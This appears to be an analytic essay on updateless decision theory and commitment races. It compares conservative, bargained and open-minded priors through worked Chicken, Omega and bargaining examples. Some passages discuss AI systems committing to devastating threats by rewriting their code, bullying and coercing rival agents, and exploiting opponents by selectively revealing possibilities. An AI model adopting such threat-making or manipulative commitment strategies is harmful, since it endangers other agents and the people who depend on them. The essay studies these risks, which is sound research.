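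In one of their experiments, worst-case planning protected an agent from a bad prior. The agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, which pay out 70 and 30 per cent of the time. In risky worlds, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it plays the better machine. In safe worlds it never does. Aryal and colleagues made 99 per cent of worlds risky, and compared the infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary one whose prior made only 1 per cent of them risky. The ordinary agent suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, and the infra-Bayesian agent in 4 per cent. The ordinary agent resembles the driver who gave crazy opponents a probability of 1 per cent. With a correct prior, the ordinary agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

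When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible policy, against 0.4 for an ordinary agent with a correct prior. In another experiment, the agent knows only that the first machine's chance of paying out is between 30 and 70 per cent, that the second's is between 40 and 80, and that these chances might change at every step. It always plays the second machine, however often the first one pays more. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an adversary might be making the first machine look attractive. But it means the agent has settled its choice before seeing any evidence, which a conservative prior should prevent.

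### Whether pessimism favors waiting

Neither experiment lets the agent choose when to commit. Economists have studied that choice in investors who can fund an irreversible project now or later. Pessimism often makes such investors act sooner.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, Miao and Wang (2004) give an example of a project that costs 145 and is now worth 100. Its value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods, and a payoff one period later is worth only a fifth as much to the investor. Suppose the value has risen once, to 150. Investing now would earn 5, while investing after a second rise, to 225, would earn 80. With even odds of a rise, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. Now suppose the investor thinks the chance of a rise could be either a half or a quarter, and plans for the lower chance. Waiting is then worth only 4, so they invest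 immediately and earn 5.

Waiting is valuable because the future might turn out well, and a pessimist gives that possibility less weight. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) find that more Knightian uncertainty lowers the value of an opportunity to invest. Miao and Wang show that it can be optimal for an extremely pessimistic investor to ignore the value of waiting altogether.

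Whether pessimism makes investors commit earlier or later depends on whether committing ends their uncertainty. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, explains that pessimists invest early when they receive a fixed sum at once, because investing then ends the uncertainty. If the project starts to pay only after a delay, investors remain uncertain after committing, and with enough delay or enough uncertainty, pessimists invest later. Other economists have found that pessimism can also delay investment when the project pays a continuing stream of income.

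A vow to punish unfair demands is more like the delayed project, because its payoff depends on whom the agent meets years later. Pessimism should therefore count against it. But waiting has a worst case too, and which option has the better worst case depends on which opponents are in the set. In Chicken, suppose the set contains both responsive and stubborn drivers. Committing has a worst case of −10 and learning first has a worst case of −1, so the agent doesn't commit. If the set also contains someone who inflicts a loss of 20 on any driver who hasn't committed, committing has the better worst case and the agent commits at once.

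A set has a clear advantage over a catch-all because the agent can define it by a loose constraint, such as that the other driver will either dare or swerve, for whatever reason. The set then includes the crazy driver even if the agent has never imagined one. But such a wide set also includes drivers who seem responsive and then dare. Learning first can then also end in a crash, so the agent yields to everyone, including the drivers who would have swerved.

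### Weights set by bargaining

Demski proposes treating the agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, an idea he credits to suggestions from the researcher Scott Garrabrant and from Diffractor. The hypotheses agree on a policy, for instance by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. One can then work out which prior would have justified that policy. This prior need not give a fair coin even odds.

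He illustrates this with an agent that has $500 and will receive Omega's offer five times, always about the same coin. For each $100 the agent pays in the tails branch, it gains $10,000 in the heads branch. He assumes that if the two branches fail to agree, both end up with nothing, so the bargain maximises the product of their final wealth.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
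|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The bargaining agent pays twice and then stops. An ordinary UDT agent with even odds would pay all five times, which gives an expected final wealth of $25,250, compared with $10,400 for paying twice. Each further payment takes a larger share of the money left in the tails branch, so the bargainer for that branch eventually refuses.

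If the payoffs are added together, a prior justifies paying twice only if it gives heads a probability of exactly 1/101. An ordinary updateless agent pays every time if heads is more probable than that and never pays if it is less probable. At 1/101 it is indifferent, so paying twice is as good as paying any other number of times. The bargain therefore can't be replaced by a new set of probabilities, because the agent would still need the bargain to choose among the policies those probabilities rank equally.

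In 2025, Demski turned the idea into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT*. The fallback is now whatever policy an agent that updates would follow. Starting from there, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

∏ᵢ [Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(fallback)],

where Uᵢ is expected utility under hypothesis i. Since the product of two losses is positive, as a commenter pointed out, the rule also has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

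Demski designed the rule for an AI system that has to learn what people value. In his example, people value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the system will soon find out which. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value them, and puppies, which are harder to produce, are worth 90. The value under each hypothesis also includes what the system would have made in the world where the other is true. Making rainbows in both worlds has an expected value of 100, making puppies in both has 90, and making whatever people value in each has 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Geometric UDT rules this out by requiring at least as much value under the puppy hypothesis as an agent that updates would produce.

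A commenter replied that rainbows are the right answer if people care equally about both worlds, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that even odds are the best description of what people want. If the odds instead reflect ignorance of what people value, he considers the all-rainbow policy an avoidable catastrophe in the case where they value puppies.

The same rule would make an agent wary of early commitments, since the agent could commit only if it did at least as well under every hypothesis as it would by updating. In Chicken, a driver that updates gets −1 whether the opponent is responsive or stubborn. Committing to dare raises this to 1 against a responsive opponent but lowers it to −10 against a stubborn one, so the rule forbids the commitment however unlikely a stubborn opponent is.

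But the rule can block too much. Learning the opponent's type first would gain 2 against a responsive driver and 0 against a stubborn one. The product of the gains is zero, so the rule scores this policy the same as the fallback. Demski notes a similar failure when two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that anything good under one is bad under the other. If the set of hypotheses is broad enough, each may have such an opposite, which leaves the agent with the updating policy. He suggests that gains under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, rather than all of them, might have to be enough.

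The result also depends on the choice of fallback and on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. In the example with five offers, an agent that updates never pays, so the tails branch would keep its $500. With that as the fallback, the tails branch will veto even one payment if the two sides of the coin count as separate hypotheses, but the agent can pay every time if the fair coin counts as a single hypothesis. Demski suggests weighting each gain by its hypothesis's probability, which makes the result less sensitive to this division. The tails branch keeps its veto, though, because any payment still leaves it worse off than the fallback.

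### A narrow prior copied from the designers

The Interlocutor makes a simpler suggestion when Demski asks him to imagine designers who know the correct human utility function, have a working UDT system, and only need to choose its prior. He says they should use "exactly our own prior". A broader prior would lead the system to make sacrifices for worlds its designers don't believe in, while one that contained too much knowledge would make it turn down bargains they approve of. For example, if the system had known all along that Omega's coin would land tails, it would never pay.

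The Interlocutor offers the designers' own beliefs as the natural prior for UDT, not as a way to delay commitments. This prior would delay them only if those beliefs favored waiting. A system with Kokotajlo's present beliefs would probably hold back, but one with the beliefs he held when he first resolved to be updateless might have made commitments immediately.

A copied prior also has the same gaps as the original. If the designers have never heard of the Nash solution, the system initially gives no probability to a rival who has committed to it. Demski adds that agents need broad priors to learn, so designers who keep the prior narrow to exclude strange worlds may also exclude the one the system is in.

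Copying a person's prior requires knowing what it is, and people can't write theirs down. Choosing a prior takes some judgement even in a toy problem. In counterfactual mugging, the coin has already landed tails when the story begins, and the theorist has to supply the even odds from before the toss. Demski thinks that getting from a problem's description to a sensible prior is important enough to study in its own right.

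The Interlocutor then proposes that the system should study people and estimate their prior. Demski asks whether it should be updateless about that estimate too. Suppose the designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and following UDT with even odds on each would lead to a catastrophe according to the correct one. The system could work out which candidate is correct, but if it were updateless, it would keep using even odds. The Interlocutor concedes that the system should update in this case.

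## The view that the prior itself must stay open to revision

The Interlocutor concedes that an AI system that estimates human beliefs should update on which prior is correct. If so, perhaps every updateless agent should be ready to exchange its prior for a better one. This view is the main rival to the conservative prior. Its defenders agree that an agent should judge its commitments from a standpoint before the evidence came in, but they don't think it has to be the standpoint the agent started from. A prior can only be cautious about possibilities it can represent, so they think an agent that discovers a missing possibility should add it to the prior and then judge its commitments again.

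### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

Macé and colleagues developed this view for agents that are unaware of some possibilities. An agent that is uncertain about a possibility gives it some probability, whereas an unaware agent has never thought of it. For example, someone who discovers a rule of a board game halfway through playing it undergoes *awareness growth*, which means they think of a possibility to which they had assigned no probability. An agent that commits early has had little time to think, so it is more likely to discover something later that would have changed its plan.

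A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. This makes it dynamically consistent, but the plan may not specify an action it can take, for instance if the newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. Macé and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since the agent could follow the closest plan that is still possible. They object mainly that the agent keeps acting on a prior that leaves out something important.

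An *open-minded* updateless agent revises its prior whenever its awareness grows. The new prior is the one it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. The agent then follows the policy that is best under the new prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

Revising a prior is different from Bayesian updating. An agent that has thought only of X and Y is certain that one of them is true. If it now thinks of Z, which is incompatible with both, updating can't help, because it never raises a probability from zero. The agent has to write a new prior that includes Z. The new prior also ignores what the agent has observed. Even if the agent thought of Z because it had just seen strong evidence for Z, the new prior gives Z only the probability that was reasonable before that evidence.

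### A driver who has never thought of the crazy type

In the main example, a driver in the game of Chicken is at first aware only of responsive opponents, so it commits to daring. The other driver then dares too, which the first driver had not thought possible, and the surprise makes it think of crazy opponents, who dare regardless. Macé and colleagues count drivers who have predicted wrongly as crazy, so a crazy opponent need not be irrational. They also suggest that in more realistic cases the other party may have committed itself to a standard of fairness that the agent hasn't conceived of.

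A closed-minded driver carries on and crashes. An open-minded driver works out p, the probability it should have assigned to crazy opponents at the outset. With the earlier payoffs, daring to the end is worth 1 − 11p. Yielding after thinking of the crazy type is worth −1 against either type, because a responsive opponent will foresee it and dare. The driver therefore yields if p is above 2/11, the same threshold as before.

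| The driver | Against a responsive opponent | Against a crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 1 | −10 |
| Open-minded, and decides p should have been 5 per cent | 1 | −10 |
| Open-minded, and decides p should have been 50 per cent | −1 | −1 |

The driver that settles on 5 per cent is still fully updateless. It drives on even though it can now be sure that this opponent is crazy, because at 5 per cent a policy of daring was worth 0.45 and a policy of yielding was worth −1. Open-mindedness corrects omissions from the prior but not badly chosen probabilities, so it would not have saved the earlier driver who gave crazy opponents only 1 per cent. That driver would also have to revise the principles by which it sets priors. Macé and colleagues think agents should plausibly be able to do this, but they leave it for later work.

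The result depends on p, and the definition of open-mindedness doesn't specify how to choose it. Dividing probability evenly between the two types gives 50 per cent. Macé and colleagues think it slightly more realistic for the driver to consider how its opponents came to reason as they do, including whether some evolutionary process might have given them a preference for crashing.

Macé and colleagues also discuss *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed when a new possibility comes in. Suppose a bargainer thought the other party four times as likely to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard as to have no standard of fairness. The odds between those two would stay four to one after the bargainer hears of the Nash solution. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the Nash solution should get. Macé and colleagues also cite critics who argue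 that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. A bargainer who discovers that standards of fairness compete might reasonably raise the probability that the other party has adopted none.

### What a catch-all leaves undecided

One commenter thought the driver could handle the whole problem within its original prior. On this view, a driver that knows its model of its opponents is imperfect should be somewhat conservative, which just means having a different prior and following it. A co-author of the post agreed that the driver should include a catch-all hypothesis and that this could prevent some bad commitments, but pointed out that the driver still needs to know what to do once it thinks of the specific possibility.

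For example, suppose a driver gives the catch-all 10 per cent, which isn't enough to stop it from committing. It then sees the other car keep coming, thinks of the crazy type, and concludes that it should have given that type 30 per cent from the start. It should drive on if it uses its old prior but yield if it uses the revised one. A larger catch-all would have made the commitment less likely, but it wouldn't settle which prior the driver should use now.

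A defender of the conservative prior can reply that an agent can adopt the policy of judging everything again whenever it thinks of something new. It can rank this policy first without knowing what the new thing will be, as long as it trusts its more aware self. It would then behave just like an open-minded agent while following plain UDT.

But the agent can only rank this policy if it can estimate what its future discoveries will be worth, which is as hard to know in advance as the right probability for the catch-all. Macé and colleagues don't try to model an agent's beliefs about what it will believe after its awareness grows, and say that doing so would take more machinery than they have. An open-minded agent doesn't need the estimate, because it revises its prior whether or not revising looks best under the old one. But it also gives up the chance to decide beforehand which revisions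 it would be better off without.

### Opponents who choose what the agent thinks of

The responsive opponent in the table beats the open-minded driver that settles on 50 per cent. The opponent, though not crazy itself, dares because it has worked out that seeing it dare will make the driver think of crazy opponents and yield. Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary can gain by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have by keeping to its earlier policy. Here the driver gets −1 instead of 1.

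They also define a version of open-mindedness that rules out any policy revision that would make the agent exploitable. In this game, an agent following it dares to the end and crashes into every crazy opponent. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer the optimal one. Revising gains the driver 9 against a crazy opponent and loses it 2 against a responsive one, which exploits it, so revising is worthwhile when 9p > 2(1 − p), which again means p above 2/11.

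Kokotajlo objected that the commitment race would begin again. If agents revise their priors when they meet a strategy they hadn't thought of, each can gain by committing to such a strategy first. The others will notice it, give it substantial probability in their revised priors, and conclude that giving way would have been the best policy all along. In his example, someone threatens an open-minded agent. The agent doesn't update on the threat, but it becomes aware of a possibility it hadn't considered, revises its prior, and gives in. Kokotajlo allowed that a revised prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, since an action the agent had already considered leaves its prior unchanged. But he doubted that this would solve the whole problem, and wanted to see how much of it would remain.

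One author replied that the agent is no worse off than if it had been fully aware from the beginning. A driver who had always known about crazy opponents, and thought them common enough, would have chosen to yield, and responsive opponents would have exploited that too. The driver can avoid this only by never yielding, however many crazy drivers there are. The author added that ordinary updating and awareness growth give other agents different incentives. If an agent revises its prior only when its awareness grows, others have an incentive only to make it aware of "things you would've wanted to be aware of ex ante".

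That may be true of any one possibility, but an opponent can choose which possibilities to bring up. *Eliciting Awareness* (2023) studies a decision maker who depends on an expert to tell him about contingencies he hasn't thought of. In one example, the decision maker would respond to the news by switching to a plan that gives him 5 and the expert 1, so the expert keeps quiet, even though another plan would have left both better off than the existing one. As a remedy, the paper proposes a game of several rounds in which the decision maker keeps offering plans that depend only on the contingencies he knows about so far, but two agents racing to commit have no such procedure.

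Selective disclosure can leave an open-minded agent worse off than either ignorance or full awareness. Suppose the driver has thought of neither crazy opponents nor bluffers, who keep going until the last moment and then swerve. If it were aware of both, it would assign a probability of 15 per cent to crazy opponents and 10 per cent to bluffers. Daring would then be worth −0.65, which is still better than yielding. A rival who wants the driver to yield will mention crazy opponents but not bluffers. If the driver then assigns the whole 25 per cent to crazy opponents, daring is worth −1.75, so it yields, whereas it would have dared if it had known about both types or neither.

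An open-minded agent that expects this sort of treatment may decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list some conditions that could lead it to do so, two of which apply here. The agent may fear that further revisions will leave it with beliefs it doesn't now endorse. It may also expect others to respond better to a closed-minded policy, perhaps because they can simulate it more easily. So the proposal doesn't remove the pressure to commit early, though it helps agents that no one is trying to mislead.

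Kokotajlo also questioned the line between evidence an agent should ignore and reasoning it may use. Agents must think for a long time to build their hypotheses, and he expects that this thinking could produce a race even if every agent ignores what it observes. The author considered an agent that first thinks of a mathematical statement when it sees the proof. Under open-mindedness, the agent should use the probability it would have given the statement without the proof, but nobody knows how to determine that probability. The author replied that every decision theory that relies on priors over logic has the same difficulty.

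That is a fair defense against other updateless theories, but the problem for agents that commit early is mostly too little thinking, not too few observations. Suppose an agent works out that another agent's program will dare in every circumstance. If this counts as thinking of a new possibility, the agent may revise its prior and yield. But if it counts as a conclusion about a possibility the agent had already considered, an agent that is updateless about logic has to ignore it.

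### Learning which prior is correct

Demski argues that an agent may need to revise its prior even when no possibility is missing from it. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the Interlocutor concedes that a system should update on which of two candidate human priors is correct. Demski replies that people don't know exactly what their prior is either, so if the system should keep learning which prior to use, they should too.

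The Interlocutor asks whether this means people may depart from UDT when they don't fully know their own beliefs. Demski thinks this is close, but that the uncertainty is really about which beliefs they should endorse. From this, he also answers the Interlocutor's claim that UDT makes sacrifices in the actual branch only for a good reason. He says the reason comes from the prior, and a "prior reason" is good only if the prior is good.

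A good prior can't simply be the most accurate one, since an agent that had always known how Omega's coin would land would never pay. Choosing a prior for UDT therefore requires some standard besides accuracy. For a coin, Demski suggests that the odds are 50/50 if one can naturally see the toss as part of a series that comes up heads about half the time and has no other pattern one is clever enough to exploit. He has no comparable standard for priors about the strategies of unfamiliar agents, which is where the bargainers went wrong.

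One commenter couldn't see why the two candidates required any updating. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. An ordinary updateless agent can handle this without changing its prior. If its prior ties the location of the $100 to the calculation's result, it will do the calculation and open the right envelope. If it doesn't have time, it will open neither, because choosing at random would lose $4,950 on average.

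Demski agreed that UDT can handle many such cases. *Geometric UDT* includes a version of the rainbows and puppies example in which each hypothesis assigns value only to what the system makes in its own world.

| The system's policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
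| Make whatever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Here UDT learns what people value and acts on it. In the version described earlier, it failed to do so because each hypothesis also assigned value to what the system would have made in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he takes from Diffractor. They are hard to rule out because one world may contain information about another. For instance, someone in the world where people value puppies might run a detailed simulation of the world where they value rainbows, and the puppy hypothesis might then assign value to any puppies in the simulation. Demski believes the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the correct prior.

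His argument therefore applies only to cases of *cross-branch dependence*, where what an agent does in one possible world affects its payoff in another. If the prior contained no harmful dependence of this kind, a plain UDT agent could learn which candidate is correct without changing its prior.

*Geometric UDT* also narrows the difference between the two views. Demski presents it as a concrete proposal for open-minded updatelessness, but UDT could have chosen the same policy from a fixed prior. He calls that prior the "fair prior", because it comes from the bargain between hypotheses, and contrasts it with the "honest prior", which records what the designers actually believe. Like a conservative prior, the fair prior differs from the designers' own odds so that the system responds to what it learns.

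### An earlier rule from philosophy

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, had already stated a rule that lets an agent learn which prior to use. He was responding to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had described cases in which standard decision theory leads to disaster. In one, Satan offers Eve an endless series of pieces of apple, each half the size of the last, and she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. Together the pieces give her 1 unit of utility, but expulsion takes away 10. If she could bind herself, she would take only finitely many and stay in Eden.

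Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that Eve's problem was her inability to bind herself, and that the decision theory was not at fault. Meacham replies that doing well in some other situation doesn't excuse a theory for failing in this one. He proposes *cohesive decision theory*, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. In its basic form, the theory uses the agent's initial beliefs and is very close to UDT. A second form allows the agent to be unsure what those beliefs were. The value of a strategy S is then

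V(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : S) × u(wⱼ),

where icᵢ is a candidate for the initial beliefs, cr(icᵢ) is the agent's present probability that this candidate is the right one, icᵢ(wⱼ : S) is the probability the candidate gives to world wⱼ if the agent follows S, and u is utility.

Suppose strategy A is worth 10 under one candidate prior and 0 under another, while strategy B is worth −50 under the first and 80 under the second. If the agent considers the two priors equally likely to be correct, B is worth 15 and A 5, so it chooses B. If it then becomes 95 per cent sure that the first prior is correct, A is worth 9.5 and B −43.5, so it switches to A. It has updated on which prior to use, as the Interlocutor said the system should, but it still judges strategies as if it had not seen its other evidence.

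Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the beliefs an agent actually started with. He prefers something like its "ur-priors", the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. That fits Demski's view that the uncertainty is about which beliefs to endorse. It also suits open-mindedness, since an agent's idea of what it ought to have believed can change as its awareness grows. Meacham's paper doesn't discuss awareness growth, though.

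Some people asked Meacham why an agent should care about its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. He answers that the objection begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably means maximising expected utility according to one's current beliefs. He adds that current beliefs still matter, because a strategy can specify different actions for different beliefs.

### Whether any update is known to be safe

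Martín Soto doubted that Demski could separate the updates an agent should make from those it shouldn't. An agent that updates can fall into traps set for agents that learn, but one that never updates is stuck with its original prior. Demski had suggested that an agent might safely learn which beliefs to endorse. Soto replied that an agent's beliefs are part of reality too, so someone could also punish it for updating on them. For example, a predictor could offer $10,000 to any agent that would keep its original prior no matter what it later concluded about that prior. The open-minded agent would miss out on this reward, just as an agent that updates misses out on Omega's.

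Demski was willing to assume that such punishments don't occur to get clean theoretical results, as long as the resulting theory also works reasonably well if they do. He also thought an agent could get some of the benefit of both approaches by accepting repeated offers only some of the time. If the agent from the earlier example pays Omega for ten weeks and then stops, it loses $1,000 instead of the $5,200 it would lose by paying all year. It would still have received $100,000 if the coin had landed heads.

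Soto answered that the choice is just as stark for each individual offer. The agent that stops after ten weeks gives up $420,000 in the heads branch to save $4,200 in the actual one. Demski thought this was compatible with his own view, which was about repeated situations. Soto concluded that no fully general solution exists and researchers should instead study the priors people actually have and the traps their environment is likely to contain. Demski expected general theory to remain useful as its assumptions became more realistic, just as Newtonian gravity still gives most of the right predictions.

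Soto's objection applies to a conservative prior too, because an agent that waits to learn can also be punished for learning. Both approaches need assumptions about how often such punishment happens. Demski's assumption that nobody punishes the agent for revising its beliefs may be reasonable when the agent is learning about nature. It is harder to justify in a commitment race, where other agents benefit if an undecided agent has to give way.

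## Whether a cautious agent loses to agents that commit first

Waiting may put an agent at a disadvantage among agents who can predict each other, because they can pressure anyone they know to be undecided. The case for waiting depends on this disadvantage being small. The deferral inequality accounts for it by including a premium for early commitment. If that premium is large, an accurate prior will favor committing early, and an agent whose prior was designed to favor waiting will lose to agents that move first.

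### Bullies and cowards

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers agents who choose actions purely for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it threatens anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and also a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally that limiting your own options can be an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews this literature, adds that a commitment is valuable only if the other side believes it.

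Kokotajlo warns that "first" does not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the others in its own order, and gives way to whatever commitments it knows of when it chooses. A driver that commits on Monday can lose to one that commits on Friday, if by Monday it has already worked out what the other will do. An agent wins by deciding before it thinks about the other agents, while being easy for them to predict. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

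Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why they might be more common among AI systems. An AI system could bind itself to a devastating response just by changing its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. Some systems would also be harder to retaliate against than any person, and might not worry about their reputations.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described similar pressures in 1984. In his example, two people share a desert island, and one becomes someone who always carries out his threats. He makes the other work for him by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim can end this by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats, since threatening such a person is pointless. But the man with the bomb later forgets about the change and threatens to set it off over a coconut. The victim refuses, and they both die. Parfit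 thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it at the end. An updateless agent would not judge the two differently, because it evaluates the refusal as part of the policy that ended its slavery.

### What bluffers cost a driver who waits

Learning the opponent's type before choosing worked well in Chicken because the driver could tell responsive opponents from stubborn ones. Suppose now that a fraction f of the responsive drivers can pass for stubborn. The cautious driver yields to them and gets −1, where it would otherwise have got 1. If q is the probability that an opponent really is stubborn, learning first is worth

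(1 − q)(1 − 2f) − q,

while committing to dare is still worth 1 − 11q. Learning first is therefore better only when

f < 4.5q / (1 − q).

| Probability that an opponent is stubborn | Waiting is better if the share of bluffers is below |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 18 per cent (2/11) | 100 per cent |

Where stubborn drivers are fairly common, waiting is better even if many of the others bluff. If stubborn drivers make up 1 per cent, committing is better when as few as one in 22 bluffs.

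The driver can't treat f as fixed, because it depends partly on the driver's own policy. A responsive opponent who knows that the driver yields to anyone who seems stubborn can get 1 by bluffing, compared with −1 for swerving. If bluffing is easy, nearly all responsive opponents will bluff, and the cautious driver will get −1 against almost everyone. Economists have studied similar behavior in bargaining, where a reputation for stubbornness is valuable. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Abreu and Gul showing that reputation can sustain inefficient delays.

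But if committing early benefits one driver, it also benefits others like it, and the benefit shrinks as more of them commit. Suppose that all drivers are alike, that two who wait get 0 each, and that one who waits always yields to one who has committed. If a fraction c of the drivers have committed, committing is worth 1 − 11c and waiting is worth −c, so committing is better only while c is below one tenth. At one tenth, one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash and both kinds of driver average −0.1, although they would all get 0 if everyone waited. An accurate prior therefore favors early commitment only if few other agents have reached the same conclusion.

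### Agents with different priors

Soto pointed out that no rule settles for every agent when its actions should depend on what it learns. Two agents can therefore follow their priors without error and still end in disaster. Suppose two drivers each assign a 5 per cent probability to the other having already committed. By the sums above, each values committing at 0.45 and waiting at −0.05, so both commit and crash. Neither could have checked first without letting its choice depend on the other's, which is what it was trying to avoid.

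Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences will easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races. He argues that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, such as beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of oneself at Go doesn't become easier as one improves, because the copy improves too. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

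He is less sure which agents would do best over time. Committing early amounts to staking everything on one's prior, and gamblers who do that tend to go broke. But agents that always adapt to what others have done may lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them.

### Making greed unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when faced with someone who appears committed. He uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would get slightly less than $5 on average. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. His probability of accepting depends only on the size of the demand, so it doesn't matter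 when the other player committed to it.

This way he averages about $3.33 against a demand for $6, less than the $4 he would get by always accepting. But he loses much less than he would by vowing to fight. When one bargainer demands about 67 of the 100 units and the other thinks 50 is fair, Yudkowsky's rule has the second accept about three quarters of the time. The first then averages just under 50 and the second about 25, whereas their vows left them both with nothing.

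The same approach helps the driver who waits. Suppose it yields to apparently stubborn opponents with a probability just below 9/11 (about 82 per cent) and otherwise dares. A responsive opponent who would crash rather than drop the bluff now expects slightly less than −1 from bluffing, so it does better to swerve. The driver still gets 1 from responsive opponents and averages about −2.6 against truly stubborn ones, so the policy is worth about 1 − 3.6q. Whenever q is above zero, this is better than committing to dare. The driver can wait and use what it learns without rewarding bluffers, provided its opponents can foresee that it will sometimes crash.

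Yudkowsky had proposed the underlying principle in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two players play a four-round game in which each gets 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they never do. Player A offers a deal that would give A 14 and B 9. B should refuse, since accepting would encourage more such offers. But if A sincerely believes that 13 for A and 11 for B is fair, B can accept a deal that gives A 11 and B 10, which is better for both than 8. A still gets less than the 12 it would have had from the even deal, so it gains nothing by having a skewed idea of fairness.

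A commenter suggested letting each side receive what the other considers its fair share. The two bargainers would then get 50 and 33, which is better for the second than the 25 it averages under Yudkowsky's later rule. Others objected that either side could then threaten to lower the other's share without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's rule prevents this by giving a side less for each step away from fairness it insists on.

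Both versions need a standard of fairness, but agents' utilities have no common scale, so there is no obvious way to split the gains evenly. In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution that supplies the fair outcome. If two players sincerely disagree about what is fair, the rule limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. For example, if the second player thinks the first deserves only $4 of the $10 and the first demands $5, the second accepts just under four fifths of the time, and both average about $4.

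A critic made the stronger objection that the other player could examine which standard of fairness an agent uses, and punish the agent according to how far that standard is from the player's own. An agent that responded to incentives would then adopt the other player's standard. The argument for punishing agents this way is the same as Yudkowsky's argument for refusing unfair demands, so it isn't clear which side should adapt. Yudkowsky answered that capable agents won't reward an opponent for trying to be one step cleverer, and that nothing such an opponent does will change their answer. The critic replied that an agent that refuses such an opponent also loses whatever it was offered, and asked why most superintelligences should share Yudkowsky's view of fairness when they start from different beliefs.

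Wei Dai was also unpersuaded. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. He thought it plausible that the solution to commitment races is for everyone to try to win them as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

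Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle these situations well, but worries that the AI systems people build may not. He adds that aggressive commitments work only against agents who give in. The more agents an aggressor expects to resist exploitation, whether by design or because they have learned to, the more fights it should expect and the less it gains from committing. That supports a cautious prior only if aggressors learn about this resistance before they commit. Another commenter pointed out that some aggressors will already have committed because their priors led them to expect others to yield, and fair-minded agents will then face threats that would have been made whatever their policy was.

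### Thinking without looking at the other side

An agent might avoid the race by choosing what to think about before it commits. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) have little reason to hurry. An agent needs to commit before it learns the other side's commitment, whether by simulation or some other way, but until then it can think for as long as it likes. Both sides can therefore commit to reasonable demands before looking at each other's commitments.

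The post also proposes a way to keep small misjudgments from turning into disasters. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus a further half a point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Without the second penalty, a side could demand 70 per cent at no risk to itself, in the hope that the other had asked for only 30.

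The damage rises quickly with the overlap. If both sides demand c per cent and follow the same rule, each gets 200 − 3c per cent. If both demand 60 per cent, each gets 20 per cent, and if both demand two thirds, each gets nothing. The proposal therefore works only if both sides already have similar ideas of a reasonable demand. The post's author expects superintelligent agents to have similar ideas, but the two bargainers didn't.

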